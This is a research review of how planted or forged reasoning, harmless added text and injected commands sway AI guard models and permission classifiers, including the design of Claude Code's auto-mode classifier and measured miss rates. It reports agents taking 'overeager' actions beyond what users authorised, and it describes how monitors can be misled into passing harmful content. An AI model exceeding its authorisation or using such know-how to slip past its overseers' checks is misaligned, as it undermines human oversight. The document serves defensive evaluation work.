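A planted rationale might change a guard's verdict simply by giving it more text to read. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of harmless added text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and giving them to a model along with the user's question. The study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards, but not gpt-oss-safeguard.

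In one test, each of 6,795 harmful queries came with five Wikipedia passages. On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries, and 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were for the worse, so it newly missed roughly a fifth of all the harmful queries.

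The guards also judged more than 54,000 replies to these queries, with and without the passages attached to the query. They changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and judged that 64% had become wrong.

A single passage accounted for most of the changes and further passages added few, so length was probably not the main cause. On 1,569 harmless queries, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The encyclopedia text seems to have pushed guards toward "safe" whatever the query. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when extra material makes them uncertain.

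Simple remedies helped only slightly. High reasoning effort lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies. The researchers could not report a result for gpt-oss-20b because it used up its tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents lowered several flip rates, but it also increased the share of harmful changes on queries for four of the five guards.

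If the film forum's guard passes a violating review after someone adds an argument, it might also have passed the review with an added paragraph about the director's career. A test has to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of simply adding text.

### Reasoning that another model wrote

Some operators want a guard to judge a model's chain of thought as content, along with its answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 5,000 cases, each with a prompt, a model's reasoning and its final answer. Three other models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people relabelled the parts for which those models gave no verifiable evidence.

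Across 18 guards, F1 averaged 75.75 out of 100 for prompts, 70.53 for final answers and 66.31 for reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored higher on all three, at 86.96, 81.39 and 79.60, but it too did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. It missed unsafe content considerably more often than it flagged safe content.

Reasoning is thus harder for guards to judge even when nobody has forged it. TRACE can't show whether the reasoning swayed their verdicts, because it doesn't include versions of the same cases with the reasoning removed or replaced. A chain of thought may simply be harder to classify because it can describe a harmful method in detail before the model refuses.

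Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action. Each case contained the user's request, the history, the agent's stated thought and the action. The researchers removed only the thought and measured how often the guard's verdict changed. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the rate of changed verdicts under a placebo edit, which only added blank space after the action.

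On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with injected commands, removing the thought changed the verdicts of AgentDoG, a specialised guard with 4 billion parameters, more often than the placebo did, by 12.5 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and zero for StepGuard, another specialised guard.

Without the agent's thought, Claude wrongly blocked fewer harmless actions, because the thought had often repeated the injected command. But AgentDoG blocked 11.9 percentage points more of them, so the thought had evidently made it more likely to allow harmless actions. AgentDoG was a weak guard on these tasks, wrongly blocking 63% of harmless actions even with the thought.

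A further test suggests that a guard relies on such explanations when it has little else from which to infer an action's purpose. Demirkiran and Ernstberger hid the user's request from Gemini on AgentHarm, a collection in which that request is often malicious. Removing the agent's thought then raised the share of harmful actions Gemini missed by 4.4 points. When Gemini could see the request, removing the thought caused no such increase.

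Guards can also react to a mismatch between the agent's thought and the request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that when the request was translated, some guards changed more verdicts if the thought still restated it in English. Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate was 1.2 points above placebo in those cases and 0.3 points above placebo in the others. The researchers had expected the opposite.

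These results make it plausible that a false explanation could also change a guard's verdict, particularly if the guard cannot check the explanation against anything else. But both studies used thoughts the agent had actually produced, and neither tested planted ones.

### A paired test for defenders

The film forum can test its own guard by submitting the same reviews in several versions and comparing the verdicts.

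| Version of each review | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Clean, judged several times | How often the verdict changes by chance |
| With neutral text of equal length | The effect of adding any text |
| With an argument for "no violation" | False passes beyond those that neutral text causes |
| With an argument for "violation" | False blocks, and whether the guard also follows arguments in this direction |
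| With each argument reworded | Whether the effect depends on imitating the guard |

The set should include violations, harmless reviews and borderline cases. The neutral text should be about the film, perhaps its cast and running time, because She and colleagues found that related passages usually affected verdicts on replies slightly more than random passages did. The arguments must not change which verdict is correct. An argument that truthfully cites an exemption for trailers, for example, would change it.

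A reworded argument should keep the same claims and length, so that only the style differs. Zhou and colleagues used a program to confirm that the review itself was unchanged, but a person has to check that the rewording preserves the argument and doesn't cut repetition, as the rewording in the role-confusion study did.

Suppose the forum tests 400 violating reviews, and the guard flags 360 of them when they are clean. With reasoning for "no violation" added, the guard passes 60 of those 360. With neutral text, it passes 15. The effect of the reasoning is

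60/360 − 15/360 = 16.7% − 4.2% = 12.5 percentage points.

Without the neutral version, the forum would have blamed the reasoning for all 16.7 points.

Because the same reviews appear in both versions, the forum can also check whether the difference might be chance. Suppose the guard loses 12 reviews with both texts, 48 only with the reasoning, and 3 only with the neutral text. If the texts were equally disruptive, the 51 reviews lost with only one of them should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which Zhou and colleagues used to compare altered with unaltered replies, puts the probability of a split this uneven far below one in a million. The approximate 95% interval for the effect is 8.8 to 16.2 percentage points.

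Repeated runs on the clean reviews show how much of the remaining 4.2% is due to chance. In Na's resampling experiment, chance changed about 5% of verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a rate of 2.5% on text for a guard that also reads images. On 360 reviews, those rates would give 9 to 18 changed verdicts, so chance might explain all 15 reviews lost with neutral text.

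The reworded version helps show why the passage worked. If the guard lost only 20 reviews after rewording, the effect would shrink from 12.5 points to 1.4, suggesting the passage worked by sounding like the guard. If it still lost 55, the argument itself would be the more likely cause. A defence that strips out reasoning-like style would help in the first case but do little in the second.

With an open model, the forum could also look for when the verdict changed. Na trained a probe on a guard's hidden state at the point of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the chain of reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the verdict. If a forged passage had already lowered that confidence at the start of the chain, the passage would have influenced the guard before it wrote out its reasoning.

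The test includes an argument for "violation" so that a guard can't appear to succeed by treating all reasoning as suspicious. Such a guard would miss no violations in this test, but it would block harmless reviews whose authors had explained why they followed the rule.

Reading the guard's explanations cannot replace these comparisons. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy it received. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported rationales were widespread in guards that read images and text, and did not consistently become rarer as accuracy improved.

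TRACE compared the explanations of three families of guards with the passages its annotators had cited as evidence. Every guard scored below 15 out of 100 for word overlap. This measure may underrate explanations that paraphrase the evidence, but the low scores give moderators little reason to assume that a guard's explanation identifies what caused its verdict.

### How an average can hide the loss

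The forum could miss the whole problem by looking only at overall accuracy. Suppose its test set also includes 3,600 harmless reviews, and the guard wrongly blocks 180 of them when they are clean. Its accuracy is

(360 + 3,420) / 4,000 = 94.5%.

Now the forum adds reasoning for "no violation" to every review. The guard loses 60 violations, but it also stops blocking 60 of the harmless reviews:

(300 + 3,480) / 4,000 = 94.5%.

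Accuracy is unchanged, but the false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 25%. Errors could also cancel out this way in practice, since the Wikipedia passages pushed verdicts toward "safe" on both harmful and harmless queries. On a live forum, members whose posts break the rule are the most likely to add forged reasoning, so false passes would rise with little offsetting drop in the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged.

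Average accuracy over ordinary posts would hide the loss even more. If one post in a thousand carried forged reasoning, a guard that marked all of them as safe would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Averages over different kinds of violation can also mislead. The false educational context flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts overall, but 35% on privacy, 33% on disinformation and none on malware. Zhou and colleagues observe that framing blends in more easily with prose than with code. The film forum's reviews are prose, so it would do better to report results separately for reviews that name the murderer and those that only hint at who it is.

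High accuracy on clean items does not guarantee stability either. On AgentDojo, the specialised guard TS-Guard wrongly blocked 7.8% of harmless actions in their usual format and 29% when Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the same actions as shell commands. The rate for StepGuard, a newer guard from the same group, hardly changed.

### Which guards the tests cover

| Study | Dedicated guards | Text added or removed |
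|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Fixed texts, including one block of fake reasoning |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b and 120b | Conflicting commands in chat |
| She and colleagues | Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 | Harmless Wikipedia passages |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | None; the guards judged genuine reasoning |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | Five guards for agents | Genuine reasoning removed |

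Zhou and colleagues published their fake-reasoning results in September 2026, but both guards they tested date from 2025. They did not test GuardReasoner or the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, so gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is the only dedicated reasoning guard with a controlled result, and that result comes from a single generic passage. Demirkiran and Ernstberger included newer general models acting as guards, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Those models were mostly stable when the format of an action changed, but no one has measured how they respond to a planted rationale.

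## Does longer deliberation make a verdict harder or easier to sway?

The film forum's operator can set how much gpt-oss-safeguard reasons, and a higher setting could make the guard either harder or easier to mislead with the note. Longer reasoning gives the guard more chances to return to the review and find the murderer's name, but it also gives the note's claim more chances to influence the guard's later reasoning. Studies of judge models support both possibilities. No published study seems to have varied how long a dedicated guard reasons about content that contains forged reasoning.

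### Evidence that thinking steadies a judge

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared two modes of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can either answer directly or think first. The model chose the better of two responses on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a public collection of such pairs. The researchers then changed something that should not affect the choice and measured consistency, the share of choices that stayed the same.

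| What changed | Consistency without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two responses | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Claim that most people prefer one response | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Named source of a response | 91.20% | 93.24% |
| Demographic group of a response's author | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Irrelevant detail about a response's author | 89.19% | 93.76% |
| Worse response made longer | 73.86% | 83.48% |

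Thinking raised average consistency in every row. The claim about what most people prefer is closest to the film forum's note because it reports a conclusion others supposedly reached. Thinking cut the flip rate for that claim from about 13% to 8%. But none of the changes tested imitated reasoning.

Thinking also helped more on reasoning tasks than on safety tasks. Averaged over the five changes that the researchers tried in every category, it cut the flip rate by about three quarters on reasoning tasks, from 16.8% to 3.9%, but by only about a quarter on safety tasks, from 8.0% to 5.9%.

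A written rubric improved accuracy on the safety tasks more than thinking did. Qwen3-4B scored 84.19% with neither, 87.70% with thinking and 95.34% with a rubric alone. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgements require a judge to apply specific criteria. The film forum might also gain more from a clearer spoiler policy than from a higher reasoning setting. However, the researchers did not test whether rubrics made verdicts more consistent.

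*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern across models. The reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than judges that don't reason. General-purpose judges were also less susceptible than judges fine-tuned for the task, which is a concern for guard models because developers fine-tune those too.

### Evidence that reasoning models are easier to sway

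Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using THEATER, their benchmark of short cues and fabricated reasoning. They report that standard models kept about 10% more of their verdicts than reasoning models did when a short cue appeared between the two answers. They call this a paradox in which more thinking makes a judge less robust.

Their results for individual datasets show a smaller gap. Reasoning models changed more verdicts than the standard models on all eight, but the difference averaged 4.6 percentage points and reached 10 on only one. The reasoning models' accuracy fell by 5.5 points on average, compared with 6.6 for the standard models, so the extra changes were about as often for the better as for the worse. Chance could produce that pattern, because a long chain of thought has many points at which two runs can diverge. The researchers did not report repeated runs without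 the cue.

Weak models may also account for some of the gap. In a pilot test on 100 history questions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model kept only 62% of its verdicts after a short cue. But before the cue, it had chosen the right one of two answers only 53% of the time, so many of its verdicts were probably close to guesses. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 kept 91%, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company.

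Some results are harder to explain away. OpenAI's o1-mini started at 77% accuracy in the pilot but also kept only 62% of its verdicts and lost 10 points of accuracy. In the main experiments, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B but nearly 15 points less robust.

Because planted phrases reappeared in the models' thinking, Wang and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models absorb fabricated reasoning as their own. In a chemistry example that fits this conclusion well, DeepSeek-R1 repeated a planted step almost word for word without noting where it came from. In another example, which contained a brief endorsement, the same model attributed the opinion to experts and wrote that it had to reason for itself, but ended by explaining why experts would prefer that answer. This looks like deference to a claimed authority, because the model had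 correctly identified the opinion as someone else's.

The samples with short cues are weaker evidence. In the one where the cue reduced expressions of uncertainty from four to one, the researchers say the model switched to the wrong answer. But the thinking they print shows it choosing the correct answer both times, with only the order of the options reversed.

### Fabricated reasoning in related models

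With fabricated reasoning, reasoning models were more robust than standard models on THEATER's factual questions but less robust on its preference tasks. For two of the datasets, Wang and colleagues published each model's accuracy with the fabricated reasoning present, so models from the same company can be compared. The table averages results across their three kinds of fabricated reasoning.

| Standard model / reasoning model | Preference task: standard | Preference task: reasoning | Chemistry: standard | Chemistry: reasoning |
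|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 55% | 33% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 53% | 60% | 33% | 32% |
| GPT-5 chat / GPT-5 | 60% | 70% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 66% | 48% | 67% | 52% |
| All 17 models | 55% | 52% | 41% | 57% |

On chemistry, the reasoning models had a large overall lead, but results varied widely between pairs. DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead of DeepSeek-V3, while o1 was well behind GPT-4o. On the preference task, the standard models led by 3 points overall, yet the reasoning model scored higher in three of the four pairs. The apparent weakness of reasoning models on preference tasks therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

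Each dataset had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The figures also show accuracy after the addition, not how much the addition changed it, so GPT-5 may have scored well because it is a better judge rather than because it is harder to sway.

The same problem affects any comparison between different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.957). A difference in stability between reasoning models and other models may therefore only reflect a difference in capability. Jayarao and colleagues avoided this by using the same model in both modes, but they tested only one small model for bias.

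### When reasoning corrects and when it corrupts

Both findings can be true if reasoning has two opposite effects. Suppose the film forum's guard, having read the note, would pass the violating review with probability p if it answered at once. Let c be the share of wrong first verdicts that reasoning corrects, and d the share of correct first verdicts that reasoning spoils. The false-pass rate after reasoning is

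p(1 − c) + (1 − p)d,

so reasoning helps only if pc is greater than (1 − p)d.

Jayarao and colleagues counted how often each mode was right when the other was wrong on unmodified RewardBench items. Those counts give estimates of c and d for Qwen3-4B.

| Type of task | Wrong verdicts that thinking corrected (c) | Correct verdicts that thinking spoiled (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | 2% |
| Difficult chat | 57% | 7% |
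| Safety | 39% | 3% |

If p were 30%, the safety figures would lower the false-pass rate to about 20%. Now suppose the note contained forged reasoning that made the guard less likely to correct itself, with c down to 10% and d up to 15%. The rate would be

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.375,

and the guard would have done better to answer at once. Apart from the safety figures, these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured c and d for a guard that reads planted text.

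The type of added text probably affects both rates. Reordering the responses gives the judge no argument to continue, so extra thinking mostly goes into evaluating them. Forged reasoning gives the guard an argument it can continue, and models often did so in the experiments on inserted thoughts.

However, text that doesn't imitate reasoning can also mislead a judge that thinks. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that generates text, including Claude Opus with thinking enabled. Judges that return a decision in a single pass, without generating text, were at least as robust. Changing the tone of the better answer to angry, fearful or sad reversed most of the text-generating judges' verdicts, and the single-pass judges did no better when choosing between two answers.

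There is little evidence that longer deliberation makes a verdict harder to sway. Kraishan paired reasoning models with standard models from the same four families and varied the thinking limit from 0 to 8,192 tokens. Because a model may stop well before its limit, he also measured how many tokens each one used. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its standard counterpart, and no model's bias reliably declined as it thought for longer. However, he tested human biases such as anchoring, not forged reasoning. With harmless encyclopedia passages, high reasoning effort had made gpt-oss-120b only slightly more stable as a guard.

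Whether the task has a checkable answer should also matter, since planted text did more damage on THEATER's preference tasks than on its factual ones. Safety policies often require judgement, for example about whether a joke amounts to harassment, so guards seem closer to the preference tasks. This is an inference from judge models. Generic fake reasoning flipped none of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which counts against the inference, at least for clear violations. If the inference holds, longer reasoning would protect a guard least on borderline posts.

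### Whether a guard has to reason first

If reasoning exposes a guard to planted arguments, a developer might prefer a guard that writes no reasoning. Na, who compared one Llama model with and without reasoning, also trained such a guard, LeanGuard, and released it in June 2026. It is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and assigns labels without generating text. It has 395 million parameters, about a third as many as the smallest GuardReasoner.

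LeanGuard averaged an F1 of 82.90 out of 100 on public benchmarks, against 82.05 for that GuardReasoner model and 82.50 for the 3-billion-parameter version. Because the encoder is also a newer kind of base model, Na claims only that a small label-only guard is sufficient. He bases his argument against reasoning on the Llama comparison.

He estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation. His formula multiplies the ratio of model sizes by the number of passes:

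cost ratio ≳ (T + 1) × (1.24 billion / 0.395 billion),

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, on the order of 100. This charges a full pass over the input for every token. Inference software normally stores earlier computations and reuses them, so the real saving in computation is probably smaller. The saving in time is easier to defend, since a reasoning guard has to write its tokens one after another.

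Na also calls LeanGuard robust in two senses. When he corrupted 30% of the training labels, its F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. When he set each guard's threshold to wrongly flag just 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. GuardReasoner's confidence scores were usually close to 0 or 1, so they did little to separate borderline cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce the share of violations a detector catches at strict thresholds.

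Neither test involved planted text. Wrong labels alter a guard's training, so testing them doesn't show how a guard would respond to the film forum's note, which is part of its input. LeanGuard has no chain of thought for the note to enter, but nobody has measured whether the note would affect its labels directly.

Like GuardReasoner, LeanGuard has three fixed tasks, so the forum would have to retrain it on labelled reviews to enforce the spoiler rule. It came within 0.6 points of the smallest GuardReasoner after training on a quarter of the data, but that was still about 32,000 examples. Na expects reasoning to be worthwhile where a policy has several steps, combines rules or requires the guard to look something up.

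*RealGuard* (2026) uses latent reasoning, a middle course in which the model works through intermediate steps in its hidden states without writing them down. Its mean F1 was 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than GuardReasoner's at the three model sizes, and it ran 12.6 to 15.7 times faster. So the intermediate steps may be useful even if writing them out isn't.

### Verdict first, explanation afterwards

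A guard can also write its explanation after the verdict. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to give a label, then the categories of harm, then a critique that justifies the label. Larger models, which were given the correct labels, wrote the critiques for the training data. An operator who doesn't need an explanation can stop the guard after the label.

The researchers trained the same model on the same data to give either its verdict or its explanation first. With 15,000 examples, the verdict-first guard had an accuracy of 81.2% and a macro F1 (the average across harm categories) of 76.4, while the explanation-first guard scored 78.1% and 69.3. With 9,000 examples, the gap was smaller, and the explanation-first guard had the higher ordinary F1. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

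Training on critiques also seemed to improve the verdicts. ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained on labels alone, although the label-only version did better on two of the four. This is compatible with Na's results, because a model can learn from explanations in training without having to write one before each verdict.

Wen and colleagues did not test either version against planted text, but the order of the output determines how such text could act. Let x be everything the guard reads, including the film forum's note. A guard that gives its verdict first computes

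P(y | x), then P(e | x, y),

where y is the verdict and e the explanation. The explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. The guard therefore cannot repeat the note's claim in its own reasoning and then build a verdict on it, and the findings on bad first steps do not apply.

The note can still affect P(y | x) directly, just as a false educational context misled Llama Guard 4, which writes no reasoning.

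When a guard reasons before giving its verdict, the note can influence both the reasoning and the verdict, but the guard also has a chance to notice that the review contradicts the note. A guard that returns "no violation" before explaining itself misses that chance. Its explanation will probably defend the wrong verdict, perhaps with the note's own claim, and could mislead a moderator who reads it.

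Many operators combine the two orders. OpenAI runs fast classifiers before its reasoning model, and the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also has two stages. Suppose the note gets a violating review past the fast stage 10% of the time, and persuades the reasoning stage to clear 20% of the reviews that the fast stage flagged. The overall false-pass rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

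The reasoning stage removes false blocks, but it also gives the note a second chance to sway the verdict. If the forum instead sent reviews to a person whenever the two stages disagreed, the note would have to mislead both stages, but moderators would have more work.

The two versions that Wen and colleagues trained would be a good way to measure this trade-off because they share a base model and training data and differ mainly in the order of their output. Researchers could give both versions the same reviews, once with neutral text and once with forged reasoning. If the forged reasoning changed more correct verdicts to wrong ones in the version that explains first, its written explanation would be the likely cause. If it changed fewer, that version's own reasoning would have corrected more errors than it introduced.

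## Can forged reasoning be kept out of the guard's view?

A developer can protect a guard from forged reasoning by withholding the text that might contain it, without changing how the guard reasons. Anthropic took this approach with auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a classifier judges the agent's actions without reading what the agent wrote about them.

### What the auto-mode classifier reads

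Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its older manual mode asks the user before each risky step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who get many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. File reads and edits inside the project don't need its approval, but shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine do.

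The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent issues. Software removes the tool results and the agent's prose, including its descriptions of the commands. Anthropic removes the prose because it could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the step. *Gaming the Judge* supports this concern by showing that rewriting only an agent's reasoning changed many verdicts. Outsiders' text enters through tool results, such as the contents of a web page, so removing them keeps planted commands away from the classifier.

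The removal also hides where the agent got its information, a drawback Anthropic accepts. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

The separation isn't complete, because a command can contain prose, such as the message that describes a saved change. Another gap appears when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then replace the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still recognise the task as the agent's own idea.

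### The two stages and their errors

The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input with a different final instruction, writes a chain of thought and decides again. Anthropic tested the stages on real tool calls by its employees, on synthetic attempts to leak data, and on 52 real "overeager" actions. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, such as by using a password it happened to find.

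| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False passes, 52 overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False passes, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in the film forum's two-stage example, the second stage can only release what the first has flagged, so it could not have reduced false passes. The published figures imply that it was good at recognising false alarms, since it released about 95% of the flagged harmless calls, but only about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged data leaks. The rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% is not evidence that reasoning made the classifier worse at judging danger, because the first stage achieved its lower rate by blocking about 20 times as many harmless calls as the two stages together.

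The 17% is also imprecise. It amounts to about nine of the 52 actions, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

A false block does little harm here because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person. A film-forum member gets no automatic second attempt when a harmless review is removed, so a strict first stage would do more harm on the forum.

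### What Anthropic compared, and what the classifier still missed

Anthropic also tested the classifier with more input and with less. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results worsened its performance on the overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest false passes, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either version.

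The first result is consistent with the agent's arguments swaying the classifier, but length could also explain it. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read, and in She and colleagues' study, harmless encyclopedia passages were enough to change guards' verdicts. The classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

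In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but then accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. In other cases, the weak evidence was that the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

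Withholding the agent's reasoning cannot prevent this error, because the classifier gave too much weight to genuine evidence from the user. The film forum's note could mislead a guard in the same way, since it looks like evidence of an earlier check. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guards on this kind of distinction. Each of its 50 scenarios has two contexts where the operation is lawful and two where it is forbidden, so a guard that accepts any sign of permission will fail some of them.

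Anthropic's current rules are stricter about consent. According to the *permission modes* page of the product's documentation, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to lift a block, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. Saying only that force-pushing is allowed does not lift the block, and an approval normally covers one action.

### Newer figures

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The 11% that auto mode missed does not update the 17% figure for the 52 overeager actions, which are harder to recognise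 because they look like reasonable problem-solving. The post gives no new result for those actions.

The safety organisation Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

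Most of the strengthening came from giving the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Claude Code's own software checks for unsaved work, so that information doesn't depend on the agent's account. The classifier still couldn't see the agent's arguments.

The post also reports that none of 720 attempts to plant commands succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because even with no permission checks, on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

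An outside test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, was much less favourable. It used tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had a false-pass rate of 81% across the test's 128 scenarios. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The 81% therefore measures the whole permission system on hard cases, whereas Anthropic's 17% measures only the classifier, on incidents from ordinary use.

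### Evidence in place of explanations

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an approver that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A second model then reads a short report of the observed effects, such as changed files and attempted connections, and decides whether to approve the command. They tested the approver on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

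| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver had no report, reading the dialogue reduced harm but made it block even more of the dangerous tasks' harmless twins. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm further and left the false blocks unchanged. Only the observed effects let the approver tell the dangerous tasks from their twins.

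When the approver already had that report, adding the dialogue seems to have made its decisions worse, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The benchmark also favours an approver that ignores the dialogue, because none of the requests called for destroying the protected file. Still, the pattern fits Demirkiran and Ernstberger's finding that an agent's explanations matter most when a guard has little other information.

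In the same test, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. But the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so these results don't measure the classifier that Anthropic deploys.

OpenAI withholds much less from the equivalent reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the tool results, and that only the hidden chain of thought is withheld. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and, across three categories of attack, 99.3% of actions caused by planted commands. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

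Those results suggest that a reviewer can perform well even when it reads the agent's prose. They don't show that withholding that prose is unnecessary, because OpenAI tested synthetic dangerous actions, whereas Anthropic's 52 were real. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Google withholds more than Anthropic does. Its reviewer for AI agents in Chrome sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Google acknowledges that this reviewer has less context, but points out that its job is also simpler.

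### What a content guard can leave out

Auto mode can hide the agent's arguments from the guard because the harm would come from the action. For a chat reply, this works only partly. An operator can show the guard only the final answer, but the guard will then miss harmful material that appears only in the chat model's chain of thought. In a film forum post, the note can't be separated from the spoiler at all, because the member wants to publish both.

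Auto mode has the same problem when the agent's output is a message. The classifier reviews what the agent sends to other agents. When the agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier also reviews that agent's final report. According to Anthropic, if the classifier flags the report, the software still delivers it with a warning attached.

The forum can at least withhold text the policy doesn't cover. Suppose its submission form has a box where members can explain their post to the moderators. The software could send the guard the title and review it needs, and show the explanation only to human moderators. The guard would then miss some true explanations, for example that the trailer already shows the twist. The forum could instead supply facts from its own records, such as a list of what each trailer reveals and the result of any real earlier check.

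Software could also try to delete arguments from the post itself. But deciding which passages are arguments is another judgement about untrusted text, and the software would sometimes delete part of a legitimate review.

### Role tags, rewording and splitting

Three partial measures leave the content in view but change how it reaches the guard. The evidence for them is mostly indirect.

The simplest measure is to neutralise imitation role tags. Before the guard reads a post, software converts anything that looks like a role tag into ordinary characters, so the post cannot create a false boundary between the member's text and the guard's. This does little harm on a film forum, but a programming forum might need to preserve tags that members quote for good reasons. The guard may also lose a useful sign that somebody tried to imitate a tag. The measure doesn't address style, which had more effect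 than the tags in Ye and colleagues' experiments, and the film forum's note doesn't need tags.

Rewording addresses style directly by having a second model paraphrase the post in plain language for the guard to judge. The main evidence for this defense is an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which forged passages lost most of their effect on chat models once reworded. However, the researchers knew which passage was forged and tailored their rewording instructions to the target model's habits. A forum would have to reword every post without knowing whether it contained a forgery.

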